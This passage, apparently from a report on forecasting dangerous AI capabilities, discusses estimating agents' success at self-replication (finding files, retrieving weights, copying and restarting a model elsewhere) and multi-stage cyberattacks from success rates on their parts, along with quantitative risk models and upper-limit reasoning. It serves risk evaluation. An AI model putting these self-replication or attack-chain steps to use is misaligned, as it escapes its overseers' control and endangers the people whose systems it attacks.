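The link also depends on which benchmarks go into the fit. BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI's index ranked Gemini higher. A new training method that improved performance on some kinds of task much more than others would change the task difficulties, which the researchers would have to estimate again.

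### Forecasting the parts of a task

Models can usually do parts of a task before they can do all of it, so success rates on the parts can provide a trend to extrapolate. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) takes this approach to self-replication, combining success rates on tasks such as finding an agent's files, retrieving a model's weights, copying files between computers and starting the model elsewhere.

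Multiplying the success rates of a task's parts gives the exact chance of completing the whole task if each rate is the chance of success *given that the earlier parts succeeded*. Tests of isolated skills don't measure that. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses a study by Phuong and colleagues (2024) that shows how much this difference can matter. The original researchers divided a task into four milestones and started an agent ten times from a prepared state at each one. Two Gemini models failed all forty attempts. The researchers treated the milestones as independent and calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for the chance of completing the whole task.

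Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given a limit of about 9 percent, more than 200 times as high. If an agent that can pass one milestone can usually pass them all, the forty milestone attempts provide little more evidence than forty attempts at the whole task, and 9 percent is the better limit. An agent may also reach a milestone in a different state from the one testers prepared. Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that estimates from milestones can underestimate how often an agent completes the whole task.

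Errors in the other direction are also possible, because parts that work separately may not work together. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built simulated networks out of software flaws that agents had already exploited one at a time, keeping only combinations in which each break-in should have made the next one possible. Agents completed the attack on 62 percent of these networks, though some failures may only reflect a one-hour limit. The researchers then tested leading agents on the networks where an attack had succeeded, and 24.5 to 47.0 percent of the runs that got through the first stage failed to complete the rest.

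#### Models of whole attacks

Quantitative risk models connect benchmark scores to real losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, for attacks ranging from phishing to espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. It calculates the chance of success by dividing the attack into stages, such as gaining access, moving through the network and causing damage. Every stage must succeed for the attack to succeed, but a stage may require all of its techniques to work or only one of several.

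Experts supplied the connection to benchmarks by estimating, for example, how likely a stage would be to succeed if attackers had a model able to solve a particular Cybench task. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had done this for one step of an attack. For the full models, nine cybersecurity experts made two rounds of estimates for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. Each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, so the researchers used language models to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios.

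The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. In the ransomware scenario, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In two other scenarios, 2025 AI appeared to make attackers less dangerous, partly because the simulated experts' uncertainty ranges were narrower than those in the estimates for attackers without AI.

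Nobody has validated these models against real attacks. Murray and colleagues write that there is no objective data linking a benchmark score to uplift at any stage, and they advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, and their method doesn't cover completely new kinds of attack. Since then, Mythos Preview has solved every Cybench task Anthropic gave it, so the parts of the models that rely on Cybench can't measure further progress.

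*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) similarly multiplies estimates for each stage of an attack, using illustrative values. The result is an 8.4 percent chance of success, while evidence from a cyber range gives 60 percent for the same quantity. The range started from a fixed point of entry, which may explain part of the difference, but a developer would make very different decisions at 8 percent and at 60 percent.

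Human trials could replace some of the expert judgment. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes fitting a weighted sum of benchmark scores to measured uplift, then using it to estimate the uplift from each new model. Testers would run new human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate passed a set level. But a formula with three benchmarks has at least three weights, so researchers would need more than three comparable trials to test it at all. The laboratory trial described earlier took eight weeks, and even its results for intermediate steps left the size of the uplift unclear.

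### An example with three parts

Suppose a task has three parts, and a forecaster expects the next model to succeed at them 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. Each figure could be wrong by about 10 points either way. If success on one part doesn't affect success on the others, and the model tries each part once, it would complete the task 34 percent of the time. If the errors in the three figures are independent, the range is about 25 to 42 percent. If a new training method could shift all three figures together by up to 10 points in either direction, the range would be 21 to 50 percent.

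The table combines the same three figures in different ways. The last column shows when the whole task would reach a 50 percent success rate, relative to the next model's release, assuming a slope of 4 and a gain of one unit of ability a year, as in earlier examples.

| How the parts combine | Next model's success rate | When success reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, one try at each part | 34% | 1.6 months after |
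| Failures fully correlated | 60% | 1.2 months before |
| Independent, two tries at each part | 73% | 1.9 months before |
| One try, plus an unlisted fourth part at 20% | 7% | 5.5 months after |

For the next model, the rule for combining the parts matters more than the figures for each part. Even if the forecaster has predicted every part perfectly, the estimate can range from 34 to 73 percent depending on the rule. More tests of the separate parts wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. Testers would have to run the whole chain, or at least pairs of parts, to see whether failures occur together and whether the agent recovers from them.

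The date is less sensitive. The first three rules give dates that differ by only three and a half months, because all the parts are improving quickly, and independent errors in the parts change the date by less than one month. If progress were four times slower, these differences would be four times as long.

The unlisted part has the largest effect on the date. It delays success by about four months if it improves as fast as the other parts. If it doesn't improve at all, the success rate never rises above 20 percent, and the forecaster will keep wrongly predicting success.

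### Setting limits with an incomplete list

All these methods rely to some degree on choosing the right things to measure in advance. A tester who counts rare successes or fine-tunes a small model has to choose a task that represents the danger, and difficulty models depend on which benchmarks go into them. If the dangerous ability requires something else, a good forecast of the chosen task won't help predict it.

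Even so, a forecaster can set an upper limit on the success rate without a complete list of the task's steps. If an agent completes one necessary step in 1 percent of attempts, it completes the whole task in at most 1 percent. At the pace in the example, the success rate on that step would take about 14 months to reach 50 percent. A developer that releases a model every two months could reasonably conclude that its next one or two models would still fail the task most of the time.

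The limit holds only if the step is necessary, and agents sometimes find a way around a step that seemed to be, as they did on Zero Energy. The limit is also for a single attempt, so a 1 percent success rate may not stop an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

Progress can also be much faster than the forecaster assumed. At the example's pace, the rise from 0.8 to 72.4 percent in Anthropic's Firefox experiment would have taken 17 months instead of about two. A developer that measured this one step in February would have had a correct limit for Opus 4.6 but would have been badly wrong about the next model.
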